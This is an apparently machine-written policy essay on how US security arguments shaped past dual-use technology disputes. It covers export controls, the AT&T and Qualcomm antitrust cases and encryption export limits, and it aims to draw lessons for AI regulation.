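# National-security arguments in past fights over dual-use technology, and what they predict for AI

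## Security claims in technology policy: terms and tests

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Encryption software protects both bank transfers and military orders, and a satellite camera can photograph both crops and airfields. Governments regulate such technology under ordinary law on trade, competition, research and speech. When they do, someone usually argues for security exceptionalism, the claim that ordinary rules or freedoms should give way because a technology bears on national security. In the United States, officials, legislators and firms have made that claim in disputes over antitrust, encryption, satellites, biological research and, most recently, artificial intelligence (AI).

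Security claims take three forms. A control claim is a security argument for restricting a technology that people would otherwise be free to sell, publish or use. For years, the US government required licenses to export encryption software, as it did for weapons. A blocking claim is a security argument against a regulation, treaty or lawsuit that would constrain a technology or a firm, such as the Defense Department's objection in the 1950s to breaking up the telephone company AT&T. An exemption claim is a security argument for leaving military or intelligence uses outside a rule that applies to everyone else. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

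People who invoke "security" may want tighter controls on a technology or looser ones. A defence ministry that wants a lead over rivals can, without contradiction, favour strict limits on selling a technology abroad and no limits on using it at home. The legal tools vary too. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) reviews ten that the US government might use to shape AI for security reasons. Some are tools of control, such as the secrecy orders with which the patent office can stop inventors from disclosing their inventions. Antitrust enforcement can work in either direction, because the government can sue a powerful firm, threaten to sue it or leave it alone. Fischer, Leung and colleagues thought antitrust was unlikely to be used for security purposes, because both law and tradition constrain such use. They found that export controls were already in use and that more were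 likely.

### Export controls and the two lists

An export control is a legal requirement to get a licence before sending goods, software or knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals. The modern American system dates from 1940, when Congress let the President control exports of military equipment. Congress extended the controls to civilian goods two years later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), Congress kept them after the war mainly for economic reasons, because foreign demand for scarce American goods was pushing up prices at home. The Export Control Act of 1949 then gave the system three purposes that have remained mixed to some degree ever since: protecting the domestic economy, furthering foreign policy and guarding national security.

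Most US export controls now apply to items on two lists. The Munitions List covers military items, which the State Department licenses under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Exporters generally need a licence for these items whatever the destination. The Commerce Control List covers dual-use items, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses under the more flexible Export Administration Regulations (EAR). To get a licence, which permits particular exports, the exporter tells the department what the item is, who will receive it and what for. The department then approves the application, with or without conditions, or refuses it. The Defense Department has a say in applications that the other departments refer to it.

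Most exports under the Commerce rules need no licence application. *Part 730*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's general introduction to the EAR, says that only "a relatively small percentage" do, because many items are not on the list and many listed items need a licence for only a few countries. An exporter looks up the item, checks it against a chart of countries, and then checks whether the buyer or the intended use triggers a separate requirement. Political decisions affect the chart as much as the list. In 1983 the Reagan administration moved China into the most liberal category of destination, alongside Western Europe and Japan. According to a Phenomenal World review of Mario Daniels and John Krige's history of export controls, the value of approved licences for China rose from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion by 1985.

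The Commerce rules cover dual-use items, purely civilian items, and some exclusively military items that the government thinks do not warrant the stricter regime. The two lists therefore do not separate civilian products from military ones, and officials can move a product from one list to the other without any change in the product. The move may determine whether a firm can compete for foreign customers.

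Under US law, technology can be exported without leaving the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export to include any release of controlled technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program) to a foreign person in the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. An engineer in California makes one by showing a visiting colleague from abroad how a controlled manufacturing process works, and even a spoken briefing is enough. The State Department does not use the phrase "deemed export", but its definition of an export also includes disclosing technical data to a foreign person in the United States. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* explains that the reason for such rules is that working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information.

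The Commerce and State departments use different rules to decide which country receives an export when knowledge is shared with a foreign national. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, Commerce looks to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, while State counts every country where the person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident. Briefing a former Iranian citizen who is now a Canadian citizen would therefore be an export to Canada under Commerce's rules, but to both Canada and Iran under State's.

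The deemed-export rule has large exceptions. It does not cover permanent residents of the United States or, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. But the rule still gives a trade regulator a say in who may join a laboratory and what colleagues may tell one another. In *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (Issues in Science and Technology), Krige and Daniels point out that controlling knowledge puts pressure on academic freedom and raises questions under the First Amendment, which protects speech.

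### Who decides, and on what evidence

Political scientists call the process of turning an issue into a security matter securitisation. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in full in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). As Baele and Thomson describe it in *Securitization Theory*, an actor such as a minister, agency or lobbyist tells an audience that something threatens the survival of a thing the audience values, usually the state, and asks for extraordinary measures. The 1998 book calls these "emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*). If the audience accepts both the threat and the remedy, the issue leaves ordinary politics; otherwise the attempt fails. Wæver had already argued in *Securitization and Desecuritization* that a state that names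 something a security problem claims a special right to deal with it, and that people in power can use the label to gain control of an issue.

A legislature or regulator weighs the costs and benefits of an ordinary trade rule more or less in public, and the affected firms can dispute the figures. Once officials treat the rule as a security matter, the decision tends to move towards defence and intelligence agencies, and some of the evidence becomes secret. The standard of proof may also drop, because a remote chance of catastrophe can justify restrictions that a probable but minor harm could not. Leicht complains in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that officials can dismiss outside experts on AI by replying that the experts have not seen the real, classified capabilities. The affected firms may not be shown the evidence either. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the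 US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government gave no specific details of its concern when it ordered the company to keep two AI models from all foreign nationals.

Securitisation theory fits technology policy imperfectly, because few advocates of a licence requirement say that the state will perish without it. Leicht treats securitisation as a spectrum, with the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb) near one end and computers and the internet near the other, which seems closer to how technology policy works. Baele and Thomson report that later scholars also raised another objection: routine practices and specialist offices can turn an issue into a security matter, a role the original theory gave to speeches. Export licensing is a good example. The main dual-use statute expired in 2001, and presidents kept its system of forms and lists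 running by declaring a national emergency until Congress passed a permanent replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, in 2018.

Securitisation theory has a larger gap when used to judge a policy, because its theorists ask how people come to see something as a threat and mostly set aside whether the threat is real. They also tend to regard securitisation as bad in itself, but some threats are real and might justify exceptional measures.

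Courts and legislatures often accept security claims without examining them closely, partly because the agency making the claim usually holds the relevant facts, many of them classified. A judge who doubts the agency has little evidence with which to challenge it. Accepting a claim can also seem safer than rejecting it, because a legislator who wrongly overrides a warning may be blamed for an attack, while hardly anyone notices the sales lost to a needless control.

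Some of the deference is required by law. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated part of that power over exports to the executive. In the Arms Export Control Act, which authorizes the Munitions List, Congress also barred courts from reviewing the President's decision to designate an item as a defence article.

The history of the 1949 Act suggests that legislators resist controls when they can see exactly who will bear the cost. Congress renewed the Act largely without amendment for almost twenty years. According to Phenomenal World, the dispute that came closest to defeating the original bill was about edible fats and oils. Southern congressmen wanted freer trade because a surplus had depressed prices, but their resistance in committee collapsed after the chairman telephoned President Truman. Legislators can seldom identify so clearly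 who would bear the cost of a control on an obscure electronic component.

Courts still limit their deference to security claims. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice declined to define "essential security interests" and accepted that the idea extends beyond armed attack. But it did not accept that a security exception in a treaty between the two countries excused the mining of Nicaragua's ports.

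### Four tests

Whether a security claim wins and whether it is right are different matters. Judging any one case takes four questions:

1. Did the government adopt the policy, and did the policy last?
2. Did it deny an adversary anything, or otherwise protect security?
3. Did it damage the security interest that its advocates invoked?
4. Which firms gained or lost?

A policy can pass the first test and fail the second. Officials may win the argument and keep a rule in force for decades while the adversary buys the same thing elsewhere. Long survival is weak evidence that a control works, because a control that achieves nothing rarely produces the kind of visible failure that would lead anyone to repeal it. (A control that does work may have little to show for itself either, which makes the second question hard to answer from the public record.)

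Adoption is the easiest of the four to establish, but a claim meant to block something succeeds when that thing does not happen, as when a lawsuit ends or a treaty goes unsigned. Some claims fail even when a determined president backs them. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration imposed controls on British, French and West German firms to make them break contracts to supply gas-pipeline technology to the Soviet Union. The three governments resisted, and Krige and Daniels record that the administration eventually backed down.

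Protection depends heavily on foreign availability, which means whether a buyer refused by one country can get an equivalent product from another. The Congressional Research Service warns that American controls may be ineffective where foreign sources exist, and may also disadvantage American firms. Washington has therefore put much effort into coordinating controls with its allies. From 1949 to 1994, a committee called CoCom coordinated Western restrictions on trade with communist countries. Its replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 member governments, including Russia, and Krige and Daniels judge that it has severely limited power over national trade policies. Britain faced the same problem in the eighteenth century, when it banned exports of textile machinery and several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, worked to evade the ban.

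A control can succeed without denying a rival a technology permanently. By the 1970s the main American goal was to stay at least one technological generation ahead in militarily significant goods and know-how, so a control that delayed a rival by five years would have achieved that goal. But it is hard to show that the control caused the delay, because the rival might have lagged anyway through poor management or a shortage of engineers.

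A policy can help and harm security at the same time, so the harm should be assessed separately. Modern armed forces buy much of their technology from firms that depend on civilian sales. If a control makes those firms lose foreign customers, they have less to spend on research, and the customers they lose have a reason to fund a competitor's research. The control might keep a machine from an enemy this year but leave the domestic industry weaker ten years later. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the size of each effect, which advocates on both sides have usually been more willing to assert than to measure.

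Incumbents, firms already established in a market, may welcome rules that hamper their rivals. Leicht expects leading AI developers to gain this advantage from closer ties with the security agencies, since newcomers could not match their government relationships or security arrangements. Foreign competitors have long suspected that export controls have a similar effect. In a 1984 internal memo, the British computer maker ICL described a growing American "technological imperialism" and suggested that controls in the name of national security were preserving American firms' lead over their Western competitors.

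Industry also helps shape the rules. Producers of controlled goods can ask the Commerce Department to set up a technical advisory committee, which considers, among other things, whether foreigners can already buy the product elsewhere. In 1976, a group led by Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, produced an influential report urging the Defense Department to seek tighter control of technology transfers. Industry involvement doesn't make a security claim false. Bucy may have been right about the Soviet Union, and a firm can profit from a control that also keeps something useful away from an enemy.

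## The Defense Department's interventions for AT&T and Qualcomm, 1953 to 2020

In 1953 AT&T wrote nearly every word of a letter in which the Secretary of Defense urged the Attorney General not to break up the company. The Defense Department later opposed two more antitrust cases on national-security grounds, one against AT&T in 1981 and one against the chipmaker Qualcomm in 2019. In all three cases it treated a dominant firm as a defence asset, much as some AI companies now describe themselves. The argument is that the armed forces depend on the firm and could not quickly replace it, so a court that weakens the firm to help its competitors also weakens the country.

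### The 1949 suit and the Wilson letter

AT&T and its subsidiaries, known together as the Bell System, ran most of the American telephone network. The local operating companies bought their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric, and Bell Laboratories did the research. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, alleging that AT&T and Western Electric had monopolised telephone equipment. The department asked the court to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies.

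AT&T really was important to defence. Bell Laboratories had helped develop Allied radar in the Second World War. By the early 1950s, according to *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* in History of Computer Communications, the company was building missiles and managing Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

The fullest judicial account of how AT&T used that position is Judge Harold Greene's opinion in a later case against the company, *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co.* (1982). It draws on a House antitrust subcommittee's investigation of the settlement of the 1949 suit. In February 1952, during the Korean War, the president of Bell Laboratories asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help get the suit suspended until the war ended. On the same day, AT&T's counsel told the Attorney General that trial preparations were distracting key executives from defence projects. Lovett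 wrote to the Attorney General in March to ask for a postponement. According to the subcommittee, nobody at the Defense Department had independently checked whether a trial would slow mobilisation.

Greene writes that the Attorney General refused a freeze, while a later economic study reports that AT&T obtained one. The suit hardly moved, and the court record has no entries between late 1951 and April 1953.

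The Eisenhower administration was more receptive. In June 1953 its Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, met AT&T's general counsel at a conference in West Virginia. By the lawyer's account, Brownell said that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". The Defense Department then asked AT&T for a memorandum on why the department should want the suit to end, and AT&T wrote one as though the department were the author. A week later Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sent Brownell the same text as a letter, with two minor changes. In it, Wilson argued that separating Western Electric would "effectively disintegrate" the organisation that carried out critical defence projects and would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

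Wilson may well have believed this, and AT&T knew better than anyone how its laboratories and factories worked together. But Wilson was supposed to judge the company's case, and Brownell received that case under Wilson's signature.

In 1954 AT&T sent the Justice Department a list of concessions it could accept, of which patent licensing was the only major one. The two sides agreed along those lines at the end of 1955. On 24 January 1956, after a hearing whose transcript is six pages long, a federal court in New Jersey approved a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as its own judgment. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except regulated communications. Western Electric could make equipment only for the Bell System and the government, so its defence work was unaffected.

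It is hard to say how much of this Wilson's letter achieved. The House subcommittee blamed the weak settlement on both the Defense Department's lobbying and Brownell's unwillingness to pursue AT&T. Brownell had made his remark about getting rid of the case roughly two weeks before the letter arrived. Stanley Barnes, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to resolve as many as possible quickly. He later said that confining AT&T to a regulated market was a sufficient remedy. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated telephone service, had also advised that separating Western Electric was not essential, after AT&T contacted each commissioner individually. The security claim seems to have given a respectable reason to officials who already wanted to settle.

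### What the patent licences did

The decree made AT&T license all its existing patents for free to almost any applicant, and its later patents at reasonable royalties. Because Bell Laboratories did so much basic research, 58% of the existing patents had their main use outside telecommunications. Economists could therefore study what happens when a dominant firm loses control of its patents but keeps its market.

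Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, counted 7,820 patents that the decree made free to license, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. They measured follow-on innovation by how often other companies' later patents cited the Bell patents, since inventors have to cite a patent they build on even when the licence is free. To estimate what would have happened without the decree, they matched 4,533 Bell patents from before the suit with 70,180 patents belonging to others that had the same publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949. They then compared the citations that the two groups received each year.

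Until 1954 the two groups received citations at almost the same rate. The Bell patents pulled ahead in 1955, the year after AT&T offered to license them, and the gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. The close match before 1955 makes it unlikely that the Bell patents were just in faster-growing fields. Over five years the decree increased citations by 17%, or about 1,000. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and only about 6% among large, old companies. Citations are a noisy measure because patent examiners add some of them.

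There was no increase in telecommunications equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. Watzinger and colleagues attribute this to the part of the Bell System that the decree left alone. The operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a free patent was of little use to a company with no way to sell its product. The published version of the study (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) also finds a lasting increase in innovation only outside telecommunications.

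The study cannot show how much innovation a separate Western Electric would have brought, because no such company existed. It suggests that the Defense Department helped preserve a closed market in the equipment it wanted to secure. The benefits came in other industries. Gordon Moore, co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, called the 1949 suit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry, because it led Bell Laboratories to license its technology freely. AT&T already had a fairly liberal licensing policy, though, so the decree may deserve less of the credit. If Moore was right, the suit that Wilson wanted to end may have done defence more good than harm, since weapons soon came to depend on semiconductors.

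### The 1981 request and the breakup

The Justice Department decided the 1956 decree was inadequate and sued AT&T again in 1974. This time it also wanted to separate the local operating companies from AT&T, because competing long-distance carriers had to connect to the local companies' lines to reach customers. The trial opened in Greene's court in January 1981, days before Ronald Reagan became president.

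Reagan's Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wrote to the Attorney General in February asking him to drop the case, and his deputy repeated the request in writing in April. Weinberger also told a Senate committee that AT&T's network was the most important one serving the country's strategic weapons systems. William Baxter, the new head of the Antitrust Division, told reporters that he would "litigate it to the eyeballs". Bolling (1983), an Army colonel who had managed defence communications, tells the story from the military side in *AT&T: Aftermath of Antitrust*.

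A task force that included the Defense and Commerce departments, but not Justice, formally recommended that Reagan order the case dropped. Commerce officials thought the country needed an intact AT&T to compete with Japan. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, the decision was left to Baxter. He feared that AT&T would use steady profits from regulated local service to undercut its rivals in unregulated businesses, and he went ahead with the case.

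The Defense Department explained its reasons in a June 1981 study. One company planned the whole network, so in an emergency it could reroute calls and restore lines from end to end. Separate companies would have less incentive to plan together, and the department did not think contracts could make them respond as quickly. It predicted a "serious short-term effect, and a lethal long-term effect" on the nation's ability to rely on the network.

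AT&T offered the study as evidence, and Greene held a hearing on its origins. He found, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co.* (1981), that AT&T staff had met defence officials at least three times, handed over a box of materials and given their opinions on the effects of various kinds of breakup, though AT&T had not written the study itself. He also found that the department had relied almost entirely on AT&T for the technical parts. Nobody at the Defense Communications Agency seemed to have the skills to verify the data, and nobody more senior had made a substantial effort to do so.

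Greene admitted the study anyway, because the department had held the same view since at least 1956 and would have expressed it without AT&T's help. He gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study. He found nothing improper in AT&T's conduct, since the department had asked for help on a subject the company knew well, but he was less forgiving of the defence officials involved.

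In September Greene refused to dismiss the case and wrote that the government's evidence showed antitrust violations over a long period. AT&T's executives expected to lose, and they wanted to escape the 1956 decree, which kept the company out of the computer business. In January 1982 they agreed to give up the 22 local operating companies. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, which preserved the link that Wilson had called vital in his 1953 letter. But the settlement separated local from long-distance service, the split that had worried the Defense Department in 1981.

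The department still objected when Greene reviewed the settlement. Greene replied that its comments ignored trial testimony, much of it from people with close ties to the department. AT&T itself had called these witnesses, who included a former deputy undersecretary of defence and a former Air Force general. They had testified that defence agencies increasingly relied on their own communications systems or on suppliers other than AT&T.

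One sentence of the 1982 decree addressed the emergency need. It required the local companies to provide, through a centralised organisation, "a single point of contact" for national security and emergency preparedness. The government would have one body to call in a crisis, even though AT&T no longer owned the local lines. This was a much narrower solution than preserving a monopoly, but it was vague. The Defense Department pointed out that the decree didn't commit any resources to the contact point, explain who would pay for it or say how far it could direct the companies in an emergency. Greene accepted all three concerns as legitimate and expected AT&T's reorganisation plan to resolve them.

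But he was unwilling to leave enforcement to the executive branch. He wrote that the dealings between AT&T and the Justice and Defense departments since the 1950s did not "instill confidence" that their only motive had been the public interest. In 1982 he cited that history, including the Wilson letter that had helped AT&T in 1956, as one reason for keeping the settlement under the court's supervision.

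It is much less clear whether defence communications suffered after the breakup took effect in January 1984. Bolling finished his text in August 1983, so he could describe only fears and plans. He expected the loss of end-to-end control to put military command at risk, though he also thought a competitive market might eventually provide better communications than AT&T had. The Federal Judicial Center's history reports that consumers paid more for telephone service after the breakup and were less satisfied with it. It mentions no military failure, but that is only weak evidence that none occurred, because the history is about the court case. Civilians would probably also have noticed a "lethal" effect on the national network, but a slower response to some military emergency might never have become public.

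### FTC v. Qualcomm

By 2019 the technology at issue was 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, and two parts of the US government were on opposite sides of an antitrust case against Qualcomm. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, had sued the company in January 2017. Qualcomm sells modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks, and owns patents that phone makers have to use to comply with cellular standards. It would not sell chips to phone makers that had not licensed its patents, a policy known as "no license, no chips", or license those patents to rival chipmakers. Crowell & Moring's *No License, No Chips, No Problem* recounts that Judge Lucy Koh agreed with the FTC after a ten-day trial. In May 2019 she ordered Qualcomm to end the policy worldwide, to license rival chipmakers and to renegotiate its existing licences.

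Qualcomm appealed and asked for a partial stay, which would suspend parts of the judgment until the appeal was decided. The Justice Department supported the request in its *United States' Statement of Interest Concerning Qualcomm's Motion for Partial Stay* (2019). Most of the filing is about antitrust law. On grounds unrelated to 5G or China, the department argued that charging high prices is not in itself anticompetitive, that a company generally has no duty to deal with its rivals, and that Koh should have held a separate hearing on the remedy.

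The security argument rested on sworn declarations from the Defense and Energy departments. Ellen Lord, the Under Secretary of Defense for acquisition, argued that losing licensing revenue would leave Qualcomm less to spend on research and on setting 5G standards. Chinese companies such as Huawei would then gain influence over those standards, she said, which might expose American networks to espionage. Qualcomm also supplied the Defense Department directly, including on classified projects, and Lord wrote that its role in 5G would be impossible to replace in the short term. Max Everett, the Energy Department's chief information officer, warned that China could gain a dominant position.

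Lord did not estimate how much revenue Qualcomm would lose or how far its research would shrink. The Justice Department conceded that the damage would be limited if Qualcomm won its appeal, because the injunction would then end. But it argued that preventing "even a risk to national security" was reason enough to put the injunction on hold during the appeal.

The department's argument for Qualcomm was also broader than its argument for AT&T. In 1981 it had argued that a particular network would work less well if it were broken up, a claim engineers could test. In 2019 it argued that a supplier needed its profits to stay ahead, which officials could say of almost any successful technology company with a large research budget. Lord wrote that the department did not mind which American company led in 5G, but that Qualcomm was the only clear leader. Depending on one company also gave the department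 a reason to want a second supplier, and if Koh was right that Qualcomm's practices harmed its rivals, those practices may be part of the reason it had no American equal.

The appeals court granted the stay on 23 August 2019 for several reasons, only one of which involved security. Qualcomm had raised "serious questions" about Koh's ruling, according to Bloomberg News' *Qualcomm Gets Stay of Injunction in FTC Case From Appeals Court*, and new contracts would be hard to undo if it won the appeal. On the public interest, in a passage quoted by the Essential Patent Blog, the judges noted that "the government itself is divided". They mentioned the security warnings alongside the Justice Department's view that the injunction would harm consumers. The Register (2019) attributed the decision to this disagreement within the government, which may overstate its role, since doubts about a ruling and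 contracts that are hard to undo are ordinary grounds for a stay. Qualcomm's *Reply in Support of Motion for Partial Stay of Injunction Pending Appeal* (2019) cited the security warnings but argued that a point about antitrust law "easily justifies" a stay.

A different panel of three judges unanimously reversed Koh's decision in August 2020, on antitrust grounds. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Ninth Circuit Holds That Qualcomm's Patent Licensing Program Does Not Violate US Antitrust Law*, the judges held that Qualcomm had no antitrust duty to license its rivals and that its royalty rates were not unlawful. They also held that "no license, no chips" did not undermine competition in the relevant markets. Qualcomm would have won on these holdings even if the Defense Department had not intervened.

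At most, the security claim won Qualcomm the year between the stay and the reversal. That year was valuable because it spared Qualcomm from signing new licences that it might have been unable to undo. Meanwhile, rival chipmakers went without the licences Koh had ordered, and phone makers lost the chance to renegotiate theirs. Lord's prediction remains untested because the court suspended the main licensing requirements before anyone could see whether they would reduce Qualcomm's research or help Huawei.

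## Export controls on encryption and hacking tools, 1976 to 2021

The Defense Department used security arguments to protect AT&T and Qualcomm, but over encryption it spent decades opposing much of the American computer industry. The National Security Agency (NSA), the department's agency for intercepting foreign communications and breaking codes, wanted to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, while American companies wanted to sell products containing it worldwide.

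### Key length

Encryption scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure, called an algorithm, and a secret number, called a key. The algorithm is often public, so security depends on the key. An eavesdropper can try every possible key until the text becomes readable, which is called a brute-force attack. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and each extra bit doubles the eavesdropper's work.

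In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke a 40-bit key in eight days on one graphics computer that cost $83,000. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study ordered by Congress, the machine tested just over 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
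|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion (7.2 × 10¹⁶) | 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 13 trillion trillion years |

On average an attacker finds the key about halfway through the search, so the expected times are half as long. Attackers can also split the search among machines. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, used about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers to recover a test order sent to the browser company Netscape. The search also took eight days. By January 1997 an attack on a 40-bit key took three and a half hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001).

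The 56-bit key did not stay secure much longer. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, unveiled a purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 and found a 56-bit key in under three days. Working with nearly 100,000 PCs on the internet, the machine later found one in 22 hours and 15 minutes. Neither method could feasibly find a 128-bit key, which has almost five billion trillion times as many possible values.

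### Pressure on academic research

Until the 1970s the NSA had little civilian competition in cryptography. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), based on an IBM design, for its own sensitive but unclassified data, and banks and other companies began using it too. The NSA had recommended changes to the design, and the key shrank from 128 bits to 56. The National Research Council thought that the shorter key clearly weakened DES but that other changes the NSA suggested had probably strengthened it against a form of attack not widely known at the time.

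A second advance came from outside government in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography. Each user has a public key and a linked private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. Strangers can therefore communicate securely without first exchanging a secret, and online commerce came to depend on this.

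The NSA first tried to influence the research itself. One of its employees unofficially warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a conference talk by Hellman and his Stanford colleagues might break export law. The researchers consulted Stanford's lawyers, and the talk went ahead. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, but the order was later lifted. In 1980 the agency offered to replace the National Science Foundation as the funder of unclassified cryptography research, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy. The White House decided that both agencies should keep funding the field.

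At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up a study group, which the agency hoped would recommend legal limits on publication. The group proposed only that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing them. By 1996 the agency had asked for few changes under this arrangement, and the National Research Council saw no lasting effect on research. According to Diffie and Susan Landau's *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* (2002), officials soon realised that they could still control which products people used. Both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems and opposed the controls.

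### The 40-bit limit

Encryption was on the Munitions List, and until 1983 every export needed an individual licence from the State Department, which relied on the NSA's advice. The department could refuse a licence even if the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere. Officials gradually made exceptions, notably for products that banks used only for money transactions.

In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed to make mass-market programs easier to export. A program qualified for the more flexible Commerce Control List if it used either of two algorithms owned by RSA Data Security, with a key of no more than 40 bits. The public keys used to exchange these secret keys could be no longer than 512 bits. Public keys have to be much longer than secret keys to be equally strong, because attackers have faster ways to break them than trying every value. The National Research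 Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. RSA gained from the deal because companies had to license its algorithms to qualify.

The NSA firmly resisted encryption stronger than 40 bits, even though a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month. The agency had reason to worry about how many people used encryption as well as how strong it was. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. If even a few percent of the world's traffic were encrypted, however weakly, the equipment could no longer sort messages by their content.

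The controls also weakened encryption inside the United States, where no law limited its strength. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad, and supporting two versions of a product was expensive. Netscape sold a strong version of its browser in American shops, but most Americans used the weaker version that anyone in the world could download. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows with 40-bit encryption worldwide. American customers could replace the encryption with a stronger version, but many probably didn't.

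The FBI told the National Research Council that export controls had probably slowed the spread of encryption within the United States. The Clinton administration offered to ease the controls for companies that adopted key escrow, a design in which a third party holds keys that let the government read encrypted data. The Clipper chip of 1993 was its first attempt to promote such a system.

### PGP and Bernstein

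Software is much harder to stop at a border than rifles are. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and a federal grand jury in San Jose investigated their export.

Meanwhile, MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not try to stop it. The investigation ended in January 1996 without charges or an explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that it ended because of the book, since prosecutors would have had to explain why code on a disk was a weapon when the same code on paper was protected speech.

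Philip Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, had already drawn attention to this inconsistency. In 1994 the State Department told him he could freely export a cryptography textbook containing complete programs but needed a licence to export a diskette of the same programs. Karn sued and lost in the district court in 1996, partly because courts could not review the Munitions List.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, was more successful. He had written an encryption algorithm and wanted to publish the source code and discuss it at open meetings. In 1995 he sued, arguing that the licence requirement was a prior restraint because it required him to get the government's permission before he could speak. Judge Marilyn Patel held in April 1996 that source code counts as speech under the First Amendment, and later ruled for Bernstein. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals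 court for the western states agreed with her.

The appeals court then withdrew that opinion so a larger panel could hear the case. The larger panel never ruled, because the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and argued there was nothing left to decide. Diffie and Landau think the government was glad to avoid the Supreme Court, which might have struck down the controls on source code altogether.

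### The 1996 report

Congress asked the National Research Council to study encryption policy, and critics of the controls expected little from it. Many of the 16 committee members were former officials, and 13 had security clearances. But the council concluded in May 1996 that "the advantages of more widespread use of cryptography outweigh the disadvantages". The members with clearances also agreed that classified details mattered in particular operations but that the public could debate the policy without them. This undercut the usual reply that outsiders would support the controls if they knew what officials knew.

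The committee wanted to loosen the controls without abolishing them. It recommended letting companies export 56-bit DES easily if they gave the government their products' technical specifications. It thought that keeping limits on anything stronger would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt. It expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade because only very well-funded organisations would be able to break it, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke it two years later.

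### Did the delay protect security?

Senior intelligence officials told the committee that their ability to intercept communications would inevitably decline and that they wanted to slow that decline. The NSA did not claim that it could keep strong encryption from foreigners forever. A few extra years of readable messages could be very valuable to an intelligence agency, so the eventual spread of encryption does not prove that the controls failed. Licensing also let the government examine American products in detail before they went abroad.

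The National Research Council agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. American companies made more than half of the world's information-technology sales, and few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose programs such as word processors. In a January 1996 study, the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption. Specialist encryption programs were easier to find but less convenient, so people used them less.

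However, major powers already used their own codes, some of them unbreakable in practice, which the controls could not affect. The delay mostly applied to weaker governments, companies and private individuals. The committee also noted that few Americans used encryption, although they could legally buy any strength they wanted. Users' indifference might therefore explain much of the readable traffic that the NSA credited to the controls. The comparison is imperfect, because the controls also weakened the products sold to Americans.

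Events after 2000 suggest that users' indifference to encryption mattered a lot. The Cipher Brief, an outlet popular with former intelligence officers, judges that relaxing the controls did minimal damage to intelligence collection. Encryption was still expensive, awkward and slow, so few people used it, and the growth of the internet gave the agencies more to collect than ever. If so, the late controls probably protected less intelligence collection than the NSA had feared losing, though years of weak products may have helped form people's habits. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, concede that it "succeeded for forty" of its fifty years.

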